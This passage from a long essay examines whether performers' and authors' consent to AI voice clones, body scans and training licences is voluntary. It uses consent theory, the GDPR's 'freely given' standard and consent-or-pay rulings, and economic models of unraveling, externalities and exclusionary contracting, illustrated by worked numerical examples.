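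Consent can also be voluntary but invalid. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) imagines a customer who demands entry to a nightclub's VIP area, threatening either to stop coming or to spread false rumours. Either would cost the struggling club $1,000, so the owner lets him in. She acts just as voluntarily in both cases, but her consent is valid only when he threatens to stop coming. Dougherty concludes that validity depends on whether she has a legitimate complaint about the penalty for refusing. If he is right, Ruth's case again depends on the moral baseline.

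### Who removed the alternatives

Another reply to the surgery objection is that the patient's alternatives were taken away by illness and Ruth's by other people. The surrogacy paper accepts a version of this reply, arguing that a lack of options invalidates consent only when it results from other people's coercive acts or omissions. On this view, if a government knowingly leaves women destitute by failing in its duties to them, their consent to paid surrogacy may be defective even if the agency did nothing to cause their poverty.

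The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of American military doctors who, after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, amputated the legs of consenting patients to save their lives. The amputations were permissible even if negligent builders or earlier American meddling in Haitian politics were partly to blame for the injuries. Colburn also sees no reason to treat human causes differently from natural ones, because voluntariness depends on the options a person has and why she chooses among them.

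The example is less decisive than it looks, because on Millum's view the amputations could be permissible even if the consent was invalid. But the distinction between permissible action and valid consent would not help Ruth if her colleagues and clients had merely competed with her.

A third reply draws on a view the encyclopedia attributes to Franklin Miller and Wertheimer, that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer unfairly curtails the person's options. A robber's proposal does this, unlike a surgeon's. The offer to Ruth, taken alone, doesn't reduce her options. The agency's earlier offers to her eight colleagues did, so whether her consent is voluntary enough may depend on whether we judge one offer or all ten together, and on whether making them was unfair.

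The person asking for consent might also exploit a lack of alternatives that someone else caused. Olsaretti discusses a traveller lost in the desert who meets a guide. If the guide offers to lead the traveller out, there is no injustice. But if the guide insists on ten years of work at subsistence wages in return, the guide intentionally contributes to forcing the traveller. Bornschein isn't convinced, because the traveller lacks an alternative only because of being lost, which the guide didn't cause.

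Olsaretti's guide, however, controls the terms. A surgeon cannot save the patient without cutting her, but the guide could lead the traveller to safety without demanding the ten years of labour, and the studio could hire the extra for a day without acquiring a replica of her. This difference seems to be the best answer to the surgery objection because it explains why the surgeon may rely on desperate consent while the studio perhaps may not. It is less clear that this answer helps Ruth, because her agency has not made live work conditional on a clone.

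Validity may also be a matter of degree. In *Consent Under Duress*, Dougherty (2024) argues that minor duress can partially invalidate consent. The encyclopedia describes a related intuition about drug trials. If researchers give poor patients a life-saving drug whether or not they join a trial, a patient's agreement to join seems more voluntary and the invitation seems easier to defend.

### "Freely given" consent in European law

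The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7(4), courts and regulators deciding whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a company made a contract or service conditional on consent to data processing that is not necessary for the contract.

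The GDPR's recitals guide its interpretation. Under recital 42, consent is not free if a person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". Recital 43 says that consent should not justify processing where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, especially if the organisation is a public authority. It also says that consent is presumed not to be free if a contract depends on it even though performing the contract does not require it.

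The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these rules to employment in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It considers employees' consent problematic because they are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing the consequences. Employers can rely on consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In the Board's example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office, and staff who do not want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

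An extra who refuses to let a studio build a digital replica of her loses the day's pay, even though the studio can film her without one. The studio offers her no comparable alternative, unlike the employer in the European Data Protection Board's example, who gives office workers an equivalent desk elsewhere if they don't want to be filmed. Many performers are freelancers, but the Board says that imbalances of power can also arise outside employment.

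The GDPR protects personal data, so it covers a recording of Ruth's voice more readily than a novelist's plots. Pistilli and Trevelin note that it also allows processing on grounds other than consent. A company might argue that it needs to process an actor's voice to perform a cloning contract she has signed, in which case the GDPR's test for consent might not apply. If the company relies on consent, the actor can withdraw it at any time, but withdrawal may have little effect once a developer has trained a model on her recordings.

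### Consent or pay

Regulators have thought hardest about the consequences of refusing consent in disputes over "consent or pay", where a website asks users either to accept tracking for advertising or to buy a subscription. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this issue in a case between Meta, Facebook's owner, and the German competition authority. It held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor and the company must prove that users consented freely. The court also said that users who refuse data processing that the service doesn't need must be able to get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

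Meta introduced a paid version of Facebook and Instagram that November. In April 2024 the Board said that large platforms will mostly fail to obtain valid consent if users can only choose between tracking and paying, and urged them to consider a free version without behavioural advertising. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for offering only those two choices. The Act is a separate law for the largest platforms, but it uses the GDPR's definition of consent. In December 2025 the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would let users choose to share less data and see less personalised advertising. Britain's regulator was more permissive. In January 2025 it said that consent or pay can be lawful, depending on the balance of power, the size of the fee, whether the two services are equivalent, and how the company presents the choice.

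An agency could copy this model by charging actors without clones a higher commission. Following the European approach, a regulator could ask whether the commission is high enough to push actors into signing, and whether those who don't sign get the same representation. Neither question requires looking into anyone's savings.

It is less clear whether the law can recognise pressure from peers. Recital 42 does not specify who must cause the detriment, so on a literal reading Ruth's lost bookings could count. The Board's 2024 opinion also counts some harms that other people's choices create. It treats exclusion from a platform as more likely to be a detriment if people depend on the platform for their social life or professional contacts, especially where network effects make the service more valuable as more people use it. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with friends partly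 because the friends have stayed.

In that case, however, the company that wants the consent also controls access to the network, whereas Ruth's agency doesn't control what clients want. The Board's 2020 guidelines also discourage judging consent by the state of the market. They say that a company cannot defend its terms by pointing to a rival with better ones, because users' freedom would then depend on what other firms do. A regulator might likewise be reluctant to say that Ruth's consent became invalid when her eighth colleague signed.

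The GDPR may therefore protect the star better than it protects Ruth. If the studio will not cast him unless he accepts a replica the film does not need, he can point to an unnecessary condition and a lost role without having to show that he would go hungry. Ruth could be much closer to losing her home and still have no such condition to challenge.

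## The view that disclosure by some forces disclosure by others

Ruth's agency has set no condition that a regulator could strike down, yet she may still find that she can't realistically stay out. Economists model how some people's free choices can leave others with little choice, in a process they call unraveling. Once people with good news about themselves start to share it, buyers think worse of anyone who keeps quiet, so more people share.

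### Why silence stops paying

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom worked out the theory around 1980, in papers about sellers and company takeovers. *Unraveling Privacy*, by the law professor Scott Peppet (2011), retells their standard example, a sealed crate that holds at most a hundred oranges. The buyer can't open the crate before shipping because the fruit would rot, but will count the oranges on arrival. The law punishes sellers who lie about the number but allows them to stay silent.

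A seller with a hundred oranges will say so, because the buyer would otherwise assume there were fewer and pay less. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has at most ninety-nine. The seller with ninety-nine then has a reason to speak, as does the seller with ninety-eight, and so on down to the seller with a single orange. A ban on lying is enough to produce full disclosure without requiring anyone to disclose.

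The same thing can happen to people. Suppose five workers have qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An employer pays each worker who proves her quality a wage equal to it, and pays those who stay silent the average of their qualities. Proof is free and nobody can fake it.

| Round | Workers still silent | Pay for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
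| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

By the fourth round, the employer knows that the only silent worker is the worst one. She gets 1 whether or not she discloses, so she gains nothing by staying silent.

The employer pays 15 in total both before and after, so disclosure has only moved money between the workers. The best worker gains 2 and the worst loses 2. Worker 3 gave up her privacy only to avoid being paid less, and she still earns 3, as she did when everybody was silent.

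Worker 3 does worse if the act of disclosing is itself a burden. Suppose each worker who discloses loses the equivalent of 0.75, perhaps because she hates having an employer look through her records. Workers 4 and 5 still disclose in the first round, and worker 3 in the second. Worker 2 then stays silent, because disclosing would leave her with 1.25 and staying silent leaves her with 1.5. Worker 3 ends up with 2.25. Disclosing was her best option at the time, but she would have been better off if nobody had been able to disclose.

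Three of the five workers agreed to disclose, but only two of them are better off for it. If licences spread in the same way, the number of people who have signed is poor evidence of how many wanted the licence to exist.

### The person who holds the key

Peppet applied this result to privacy. His first example is a driver who lets his insurer put a monitor in his car and gets up to 25 per cent off his premium for driving well. Insurers used to guess how well customers drove from whatever data they could gather, because proof was expensive for customers to provide. Cheap sensors and digital records have made it easy. Peppet expects that once enough careful drivers have accepted monitors, insurers will treat refusal as an admission of bad driving, and the discount will become a penalty for drivers who refuse.

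Some companies have counted on this. In 2010 an American firm was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León to control access to banks, buses and medical centres. Convicted criminals had to enrol, and the firm expected everybody else to volunteer. One of its executives said that "when you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help", because it only draws attention to the person opting out.

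Privacy lawyers have mostly tried to give people more control over their information. Peppet thinks that control offers little protection here, because a person who can disclose information can be asked to disclose it. He mentions a proposal for American presidents to keep encrypted diaries that they could not open during their lifetimes. The public could conclude nothing from a president's failure to publish such a diary, since the president would be unable to publish it. Ruth, however, can license her voice, so clients can wonder why she hasn't.

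Peppet is less certain about whether disclosure under this pressure is voluntary. Privacy scholars have generally assumed that people lose no privacy when they choose to reveal something, and he thinks this assumption goes too far. One of his students found that a classmate was telling every employer who interviewed her that she did not want children in the next five years. The student felt that she and the other women now had to say something similar, whether or not it was true. Peppet calls such disclosure coerced but admits that the harm is hard to specify, since a bad driver, for example, may have no right to keep his record secret while careful drivers pay for his accidents.

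Under the accounts of consent discussed so far, the student's answer would not be involuntary merely because her classmate spoke first. Wertheimer would point out that the classmate was entitled to talk about her own plans. Olsaretti would ask what happens to a candidate who says nothing. The student had an acceptable alternative if silence would only have meant a slightly worse job, but perhaps not if it would have meant no work at all.

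In a review of Peppet's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale suggests a response similar to Olsaretti's. A government could make sure that nobody falls below a social minimum because they disclosed information or refused to, instead of controlling what people disclose. For example, health privacy matters less if insurers cannot turn away people who are already ill.

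### Posner's less worried version

Peppet credits Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a judge, with being the first to see that unraveling threatened privacy, though Posner was much less troubled by it. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Posner argued that the law valued personal privacy above the privacy of organisations when it should do the opposite. He thought people often want privacy to hide discreditable facts and get better terms than they deserve. Econlib (2005) quotes him calling this concealment "a species of fraud", and reports his view that the law should not help people hide their medical history from an insurer.

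On this view, the pressure on people who stay silent is mostly good. When everyone was silent, workers 1 and 2 earned more than they produced at the expense of workers 4 and 5, and disclosure corrected this. Posner also doubted that legal protection for secrets would achieve much, because people who are above average will volunteer the information anyway.

His argument gives little reason to welcome the pressure on Ruth, because she isn't hiding anything. Her clients can listen to her recordings and ask other clients what she is like to work with. She is declining to supply a product, which is different from concealing a defect in one. A client who books her for a live session gets what he expects, so no other actor has to cover a shortfall.

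### What a refused scan reveals

Unraveling requires that people can prove what they disclose with little expense or effort, that buyers know roughly what range of qualities to expect, and that buyers think worse of those who stay silent. Body scans, voice clones and training licences meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Studios use body scans to build replicas of actors. A studio can easily check whether an actor has agreed to a scan, and being scanned may take her only an afternoon. But a scan records the shape of her body, not how well she acts, so it does not give the studio a scale of talent on which to place those who refuse. The best actors also do not have the most to gain from being scanned, unlike the seller with a hundred oranges, who has the most to gain from speaking. A star whose face sells tickets may have the most to lose from a copy of it. If actors at the top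 of the profession refuse as well as those at the bottom, a refusal does not reveal low talent.

A studio might still conclude that an actor who refuses a scan is difficult to work with. Peppet notes that willingness to be monitored can itself be a signal. One insurer gave a discount to families who put a tracking device in a teenager's car. The insurer never saw the data, but the parents' interest in it was enough to earn the discount. A producer may similarly take consent to a scan as a sign that the actor will cooperate on other things.

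Whether the producer is right to do so depends on who refuses. Suppose that ten in every hundred actors are difficult. At first, ten of the hundred accept scans and nine of the ninety who refuse are difficult, so an actor who refuses has a 10 per cent chance of being difficult, the same as actors overall. Later, eighty have accepted and eight of the twenty who still refuse are difficult, which raises the chance to 40 per cent. A producer who avoids all twenty will also avoid twelve actors who are not difficult.

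However many actors sign, refusing a scan suggests that an actor is difficult only if difficult actors refuse more often than others. If they accepted scans as readily as everyone else, only two of the last twenty holdouts would be difficult, and a client could still infer nothing from a refusal. Twenty years of repeat bookings should also count for more with a client than a missing scan, so the suspicion probably falls hardest on newcomers, who have no such record.

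### Voice clones and training licences

A voice clone fits the model more closely. Some voices may copy better than others, and once a clone exists, an agency can play it for a client at almost no cost. A client who has heard a few clones also has some idea of how much they vary in quality. An actor who won't provide a clone might therefore seem to have a voice that copies badly.

But an actor who has never made a clone may not know how it would sound. In Peppet's orange example, if some sellers have never counted their fruit and can't prove that they haven't, a buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has a poor crate or just doesn't know what is in it. Making a clone is also a much bigger step than reading out a number. In the five-worker example, a cost of 0.75 was enough to stop the process before the end. An actor who strongly objects to being copied has a much stronger reason to refuse,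 and clients who know that many actors feel this way should draw weaker conclusions from a refusal.

This view applies least well to training licences. A developer who wants a novel can read it, so the developer learns nothing about its quality from whether the novelist signs. Readers seldom know whether a novelist has licensed a book for training, and have no obvious reason to think less of it if she hasn't. Ownership may be an exception. If a record label won't show a developer its contracts with the singers on a track, the developer might suspect that the label doesn't control all the rights. But the label could answer that suspicion by showing the contracts, without licensing the music to anyone. If novelists are under pressure to sign, that pressure must come mostly from the other causes, such as a developer's ability to do without any particular book.

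Unraveling is often incomplete even where the conditions look favourable. The economist Alan Mathios found that, before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressings consistently labelled them and makers of fattier ones did not. Peppet's explanation is that fat has no obvious upper limit, so shoppers could not tell a fairly fatty dressing from a terrible one. Buyers may also be too trusting to infer poor quality from silence, as in some laboratory tests of unraveling.

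Shared norms can also protect people who stay silent. Gabrielle Chapman, Michael Conlin and Stacy Dickert-Conlin studied roughly 3,000 applicants to American colleges where submitting scores from the SAT, an entrance test, was optional. Women and African-American applicants were more likely to withhold their scores, even when the scores were reasonable. The researchers suggested that members of these groups may have come to see the test as unfair. If actors were known to object to cloning on principle, a refusal would likewise have an innocent explanation. Peppet doubts that norms will hold where information is worth a lot of money, because those who stand to gain will keep breaking them.

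Clients who hire voice actors every week are also more likely than shoppers to notice who has a clone and to form a view about it. Peppet expects firms to be better at drawing conclusions about individuals than individuals are about firms. An agency may learn a lot from Ruth's refusal, while she learns little from its failure to explain how it stores her colleagues' voices.

### Market failure or preference

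In *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?* (2023), James Cooper, a law professor at George Mason University, asks why firms that advertise low prices so rarely advertise how they treat their customers' data. If customers cared about privacy, the firm with the best practices should advertise them, the second-best should follow, and eventually only the worst should stay silent. Cooper searched databases of American television and online advertisements and found only a handful that mentioned privacy.

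Perhaps customers don't care much about privacy. Cooper cites an experiment by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler in which Gmail users learned how Google analysed their emails to choose advertisements. The users agreed that this was intrusive, but only 35 per cent would pay anything for a version without it, and half of those would pay no more than about $15. If customers care this little, firms keep quiet because talking about privacy wouldn't win them business, and their silence isn't a sign of a problem.

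Customers might instead care a lot but be unable to tell whether a firm keeps its promises. A firm may also not know how its practices compare with those of its rivals, or may worry that mentioning the subject will put people off the whole industry. Firms would stay silent in each case, so Cooper wants evidence about the cause before governments intervene. If the cause is a lack of trust, he would start with larger penalties for firms that lie.

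Cooper writes about what firms tell customers, so his argument applies to performers only by analogy, but the same difficulty arises with them. Eight signatures on Ruth's roster could mean that all eight actors wanted the fees, or that three did and five were afraid of standing out. An agency could tell the two apart by asking some actors to decide in secret, so that clients couldn't find out who had refused. If far fewer signed, fear of what clients would think had probably led others to sign. If the numbers stayed the same, the signers either wanted the money or were responding to some other pressure, such as falling bookings.

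His point about promises applies more directly. An agency that deletes clones whenever an actor asks has good reason to advertise it. But Ruth can't inspect its servers, and a careless agency could make the same promise. If she doesn't believe either agency, the careful one gains nothing from being careful, and she may have to choose among licences that look equally risky.

### Offers that come early and expire fast

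Economists also use "unraveling" for markets in which people commit themselves earlier and earlier. *Jumping the Gun* (1994), by Alvin Roth and Xiaolin Xing, describes many such markets, including the hiring of new doctors in the United States. Hospitals once hired interns near the end of medical school, but each could get ahead of its rivals by making offers a little sooner. By the mid-1940s, some students were accepting posts almost two years before they graduated.

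Medical schools then agreed to withhold students' records until a later date. This stopped hospitals from making offers earlier and earlier, but they began to demand faster answers, and by the end of the decade students sometimes had only hours to decide. A student with an offer from her third choice had to accept it before she heard from her first. In the early 1950s the hospitals adopted a central clearing house that matched students and posts all at once.

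Early hiring can occur even if nobody thinks badly of a student who waits. She accepts early because the post may be filled if she delays, and the hospital makes its offer early because she may take a post elsewhere. As a result, the hospital hires her before seeing her final years of work, and she chooses before she knows what kind of medicine she likes or who else would have taken her. Peppet describes a similar loss of information at American colleges that offer early places on condition that the applicant accepts. Applicants who need financial help tend to avoid these schemes because a binding promise prevents them from comparing aid offers from different colleges.

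Creators who license their work or likeness now also commit themselves before they know much about what they are giving up. American courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work, voices have no established price, and nobody knows what a replica will be able to do in ten years. However, the creators' situation only partly resembles that of the doctors.

An author might have good reasons to sign before the courts decide. Suppose a developer offers her $3,000 for a training licence that will be worth $8,000 if the courts require permission and nothing if they don't. With even odds, waiting is worth $4,000 on average, but she may sensibly prefer a certain $3,000 to an even chance of getting nothing. The developer gets some certainty too. People settle lawsuits before the verdict for the same reasons, and signing early for such reasons doesn't show that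 anyone rushed her.

Licences also differ in whether granting one rules out others. A new doctor can work at only one hospital, so a hospital that waits may lose her, but a novelist can license the same book to several developers unless one insists on exclusive rights. Developers then have less reason to race each other, and she is free to charge the next one more. Pressure to act quickly, as in the hiring of doctors, is more likely where an agency wants exclusive use of a voice or plans to fill a fixed number of places in its catalogue. Ruth might then have to accept a poor offer on Friday because a colleague would otherwise take the place by Monday.

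Some deadlines have an ordinary explanation. A producer who starts filming on Monday needs to know by then whether the lead actor will accept a replica. An agency that intends to sell clones for years has no comparable need for an answer by Friday. If it sets that deadline anyway, it may be trying to stop Ruth from asking what other agencies pay.

A deadline could make her consent invalid if it left her no time to read the contract or ask a lawyer about it, since she would not be adequately informed. If the agency has told her everything it knows, ordinary uncertainty about the future does not stop her from validly agreeing to a price that later looks foolish, just as the patient in Wertheimer's malpractice case could validly settle before trial. The length of the licence determines how much a mistake will cost her. She could ask for better terms once prices had settled if she had agreed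 to a one-year term with a fee for each recording, but not if she had sold permanent rights for a one-off payment.

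## The view that each licence makes the next refusal worth less

Even if no client thinks worse of Ruth for refusing, her colleagues' clones can replace her and weaken her bargaining position. Economists call such an effect on people outside a deal an externality. They have modelled buyers who make many deals, each of which harms the people who haven't yet signed. In these models, a buyer can often pay people much less than the harm the deals do to them as a group.

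### Paying for what is left

Suppose each of the ten actors on Ruth's roster earns £20,000 a year from live work. An actor who signs a cloning licence gives up live work for a yearly fee, and each licence cuts the live earnings of every actor who hasn't signed by £2,000 a year. The agency approaches the actors one at a time, and each considers only the yearly live earnings she would have at that point if she refused. The first wants £20,000 a year to sign, the second £18,000, and the tenth only £2,000. Ruth, the ninth, signs for £4,000.

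The ten fees add up to £110,000. If the clones bring in £150,000 a year, the agency makes £40,000, although the actors used to earn £200,000 between them. Each actor gets as much as she would have earned by refusing, but nobody compensates Ruth for the £16,000 she had lost before the agency reached her.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, gives a general version of this problem. In his basic model, the buyer makes public offers to everyone at once, and each person compares accepting with being the only one to refuse. Under those conditions, the agency could sign all ten actors for little more than £2,000 each. Segal shows that if deals harm people who refuse, the buyer tends to make more of them than would maximise the combined gains of the buyer and the people it deals with. This happens because each deal reduces what the buyer must offer everybody else. Those combined gains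 exclude clients, who may save a lot of money on narration.

The result depends on the licences harming actors who refuse. If they harmed only other signers, the agency would have to compensate those signers, since any of them could escape the harm by refusing. For example, if an actor who refused always kept £20,000 of live work, ten licences would cost the agency £200,000, and it would not build a catalogue worth £150,000.

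Segal's other examples include voters who sell their votes and workers who promise an employer not to join a union. One worker's promise does little to weaken the union, so she may give it for little in return, but if all the workers promise, they have no union.

### Signing because everyone else will

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, describe a monopolist that asks its customers to promise not to buy from any rival. Posner and others had argued that such contracts would not pay, because customers would demand more for giving up lower prices than the monopolist would gain. But suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to cover its costs. Once 86 have signed, the rival stays away and everybody pays the monopoly price. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore loses nothing by signing too. If she expects them to refuse, she should also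 refuse, and all the customers would prefer that everyone refused.

In another of their examples, the monopolist needs 90 signatures out of 100. Keeping the rival out is worth 10 per customer to the monopolist, or 1,000 in all, and costs each customer 14. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the monopolist would gain. But if the monopolist has already paid the first 70, it cannot recover that 980. Another 20 signatures would cost 280 and secure a further 300 in profit from the 30 customers who remain, so the monopolist would pay for them. The next ten customers can see that if they refuse, the monopolist will buy the last 20, so they sign for nothing, and so does everyone after them. If the first 70 can also see that the plan will succeed without any one of them, they may sign for nothing too.

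Live recording could collapse in a similar way without anybody planning it. If the only studio in Ruth's town needs three regular actors to stay open, it will close after the eighth actor signs a licence, and the two who refused will lose their live work anyway.

Rasmusen and colleagues thought that customers who could easily talk to each other would agree to refuse, and that a seller might stop them from talking by making offers that expire quickly. In a later reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that exclusionary contracts are profitable only "under certain limited conditions" because they normally cost too much.

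Laboratory results are mixed. Landeo and Spier (2008), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that exclusion became more common when sellers could offer buyers different terms and the buyers could communicate, so talking did not reliably protect them. Secret offers made exclusion harder. *Naked exclusion in the lab* found that sellers who approached buyers one by one kept rivals out more often than sellers who approached them together, but at a substantial cost that the theory had not predicted. According to Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, the effect of banning unequal offers depends on whether people become more or less eager to sign as others do.

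### Data that somebody else has already sold

Some deals also reveal information about people who refused them. If Ruth's sister publishes her own genome, anyone can learn a lot about Ruth's, so Ruth has less reason to keep hers private.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this for online platforms. In its simplest case, a platform wants data about two users whose data are almost perfectly correlated, so it can infer nearly everything about one from the other. The first user doesn't much mind losing her privacy, so she sells. The second may mind a great deal, but her sale leaves him almost no privacy to protect, so he sells for next to nothing. She can't charge much either, because his data also expose her.

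When correlations are weaker, the platform pays each user for the privacy she loses through her own data, beyond what other people's data have already revealed. Suppose two users have a correlation of 0.9, and either would lose £50 worth of privacy by selling alone. Under the model's formula, that loss falls to about £22 each if both sell. The platform can then buy from both for about £44, less than the £50 it would pay for one alone.

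At any price between £22 and £50, both users sell if each expects the other to sell, and neither sells if each expects the other not to. By assumption, the platform can steer them towards selling, so it offers only £22. With a correlation of 0.9, the platform can profitably buy from users who value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The company has to compensate each consumer only for how her own data affects her, not for what it learns about her from everyone else's. As the number of consumers grows, each one adds less to what the company knows, and the gap between what the data is worth and what the company pays for it widens.

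This could explain why people who say they value privacy often give up their data for small rewards. One reason Cooper gave for firms saying little about privacy was that customers don't care much about it. Low prices for data are weak evidence of that if other people have already given most of the information away. But fewer sales would not always be better. Drivers who share their locations, for example, help others avoid traffic.

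Acemoglu and colleagues show that more competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. The platform in their main model makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and in a 2026 model, low prices result from the buyer's power rather than from correlation.

These models fit training licences better than replica licences. A developer can train a speech model to read a safety video aloud almost as well with nine narrators' recordings as with ten, so it has little reason to pay much for the tenth. Those nine recordings can't make the model sound exactly like Ruth, so a client who wants her voice in particular still needs her permission. The fit is loose even for training, because these models measure lost privacy, and a novelist who has published her book has no secret to protect. She is more likely to worry about competing with the AI.

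### Ten creators and a platform

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that hosts human creators and runs an AI system, which makes content from whatever work they agree to share. Human and AI content compete for the same audience, and each attracts attention in proportion to its quality. The platform pays a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to the quality of the work they shared.

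A creator who shares gets some of this money but strengthens a competitor. Creator *i*, whose work has quality x_i, does better by sharing if

ρ > x_i / (total quality + α × quality shared by others).

Total quality covers all the human work on the platform, whether or not its creators share it. α measures how efficiently the AI turns shared work into competing content. If α is 1, the AI's content is as good as all the shared work combined.

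Suppose there are ten creators, each with work of quality 1, and an audience worth 100. Let α be 1 and ρ be 0.2, so the platform pays out a fifth of its AI revenue. These inputs are made up for illustration.

If nobody shares, the AI has nothing to offer and each creator earns 10. If one creator shares, the AI gets a quality of 1, so eleven equal sources divide the audience and each attracts 9.09. The creator who shared also gets a fifth of the AI's 9.09, so she earns 10.91. The other nine each lose 0.91 through a deal they had no part in.

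| Creators already sharing | Next creator's income if she refuses | Her income if she shares | Share of AI revenue needed to win her signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.91 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 9.09 | 10.00 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 7.14 | 8.00 | 7.1% |
| 8 | 5.56 | 6.32 | 5.6% |
| 9 | 5.26 | 6.00 | 5.3% |

A creator earns more by sharing in every row. But once all ten have shared, each earns 6 instead of 10, and the platform keeps 40. A creator who then withdrew would earn only 5.26. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a certain choice, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when everyone makes it.

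The last column shows the loss of bargaining power. The platform must offer more than 10 per cent of its AI revenue to get the first signature but only just over 5.3 per cent to get the last.

If the platform offers a smaller payment of 8 per cent, a creator's best choice depends on what the others do. She would earn 9.82 by sharing alone, so if nobody else is sharing, she prefers to refuse and keep her 10. If the other nine are sharing, she earns 5.40 by joining them and 5.26 by refusing, so she joins. The creators could stay at 10 each if they trusted one another to refuse. With an offer of 20 per cent, trust would not be enough, because each creator would gain by sharing even if the others refused.

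At 8 per cent, the platform needs to persuade only three creators to share, because the fourth and everyone after her will then want to. If those three consider only the immediate effect on their own incomes, bonuses totalling about 0.3 would be enough. The platform would end up keeping 46.

Large creators hold out longer because they have more to lose from the AI's success. Suppose one creator has work of quality 5 and five others have work of quality 1, so the total is still 10. Before anyone shares, the large creator needs half of the AI revenue to make sharing worthwhile, while each small creator needs a tenth. If the small creators all accept 20 per cent, the large one earns 33.3 by refusing and 30 by sharing. Her work would double the AI's quality, and the AI would take much of its new audience from her.

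The others' decisions still reduce her income, which was 50 before they shared. A famous author may therefore keep refusing after less successful authors have signed, and lose more money than any of them.

### When the buyer has other sources

The first creator's refusal may already be weak if the AI has learned from other material. In an extension of the model, Keinan and Ben-Porat give the platform a stock of earlier work that its AI can always use. If that stock is as large as the ten creators' work combined, the first creator will share for anything over 3.3 per cent of the AI revenue, rather than 10 per cent.

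The calculation is the same however the platform got this stock, but Nozick's defence of her consent is harder to apply if a developer copied the work unlawfully.

The buyer might also pay for a substitute. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) considers a media firm that competes for users with an AI company, which can get content from the firm or pay outside experts to produce it. In one example, the whole audience is worth 1 to whichever side attracts it, and a full set of expert content costs 0.32. If the firm shares nothing, the AI company buys the expert content and takes the whole audience, leaving the firm with nothing.

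The firm does better if it gives the AI company 68 per cent of its content, which is just enough to make the expert content not worth buying. It then keeps 32 per cent of the audience. The firm would do this even if it had to pay the AI company to take the content. At a price of 0.1 for the full set, it would pay 0.068 and be left with 0.252.

This extreme result relies on some unusual assumptions: the AI company must accept everything the firm offers, it can hold only a limited amount of data, and expert content is a perfect substitute for the firm's own. A newspaper with exclusive reporting would be harder to replace. But the example shows that a creator with no useful way to refuse could rationally even pay an AI company.

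### What the ten-creator example leaves out

Keinan and Ben-Porat want to help a platform choose how much revenue to share with creators. They treat full sharing by the creators as desirable, partly because it avoids unauthorised use and the resentment that comes with it. In the ten-creator example, however, full sharing costs the creators 40 per cent of their income. There may be fewer disputes because everyone has agreed, but the creators could still resent the result.

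The example also fixes the quality of everyone's work, whereas the full model lets creators decide how much effort to put in. Creators who earn less from their work may produce less, which saves them some effort but also shrinks the audience. This gives the platform a reason to pay them more than it has to. In simulations with a powerful AI, the platform earned the most when it gave creators a share of revenue well above the minimum needed to get everyone to agree. Having more creators weakened each one's position, lowering both the minimum share and creators' average earnings under the platform's best policy.

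The main model's most important assumption is that only human work attracts people to the platform, so the AI can gain attention only by taking it from the creators. If the AI brought in new users as well, everyone might benefit. With ρ at 0.2, the ten creators would break even if full sharing increased the audience by two-thirds. If it doubled the audience, each would earn 12 instead of 10, and nobody would have reason to regret the others' decisions. A music service whose AI attracts new listeners therefore differs from one whose AI fills playlists that used to contain human songs. Keinan and Ben-Porat analyse a version in which AI content attracts users too, and find that sharing becomes more appealing the more strongly the audience responds to extra content.

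### Free to refuse while others refuse

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1983) imagined ten people locked in a room with a single key. Any of them may use it to leave, but the door will then lock permanently, trapping the other nine. Each is free to leave only as long as the others stay. Cohen used the example to argue that workers can be free as individuals but unfree as a group. A worker might escape wage labour by opening a small shop, but there is room for only a few such shops.

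The creators are in the reverse position, since each can refuse without losing much only while the others also refuse. The people in Cohen's room could not all leave, however well they cooperated. All ten creators could keep their 10 by cooperating, though none of them can secure it alone.

Each creator was free to say no, but refusing was worth about half as much to the last creator as to the first, so it would be misleading to defend the outcome by citing that freedom. Someone who agrees with Wertheimer can accept this and still hold that the last creator's consent is valid. For Olsaretti, its validity would depend on whether a creator can live decently on 5.26 and, if not, whether that is why she signed.

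Defenders of paid consent often say that an offer only adds an option. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1982) argued that having more options is not always better, because once people can choose something, others can hold them responsible for not choosing it and pressure them. Before voice cloning existed, no client could ask Ruth why she didn't have a clone.

David Velleman (1992) made a related argument about assisted dying. Once a patient has the option of dying, she may have to justify staying alive, which she would otherwise do by default. Velleman compared this to a dinner invitation. A guest can decline, but once invited she can no longer stay away without declining. He thought a new option could harm someone even if she then made the best choice available to her.

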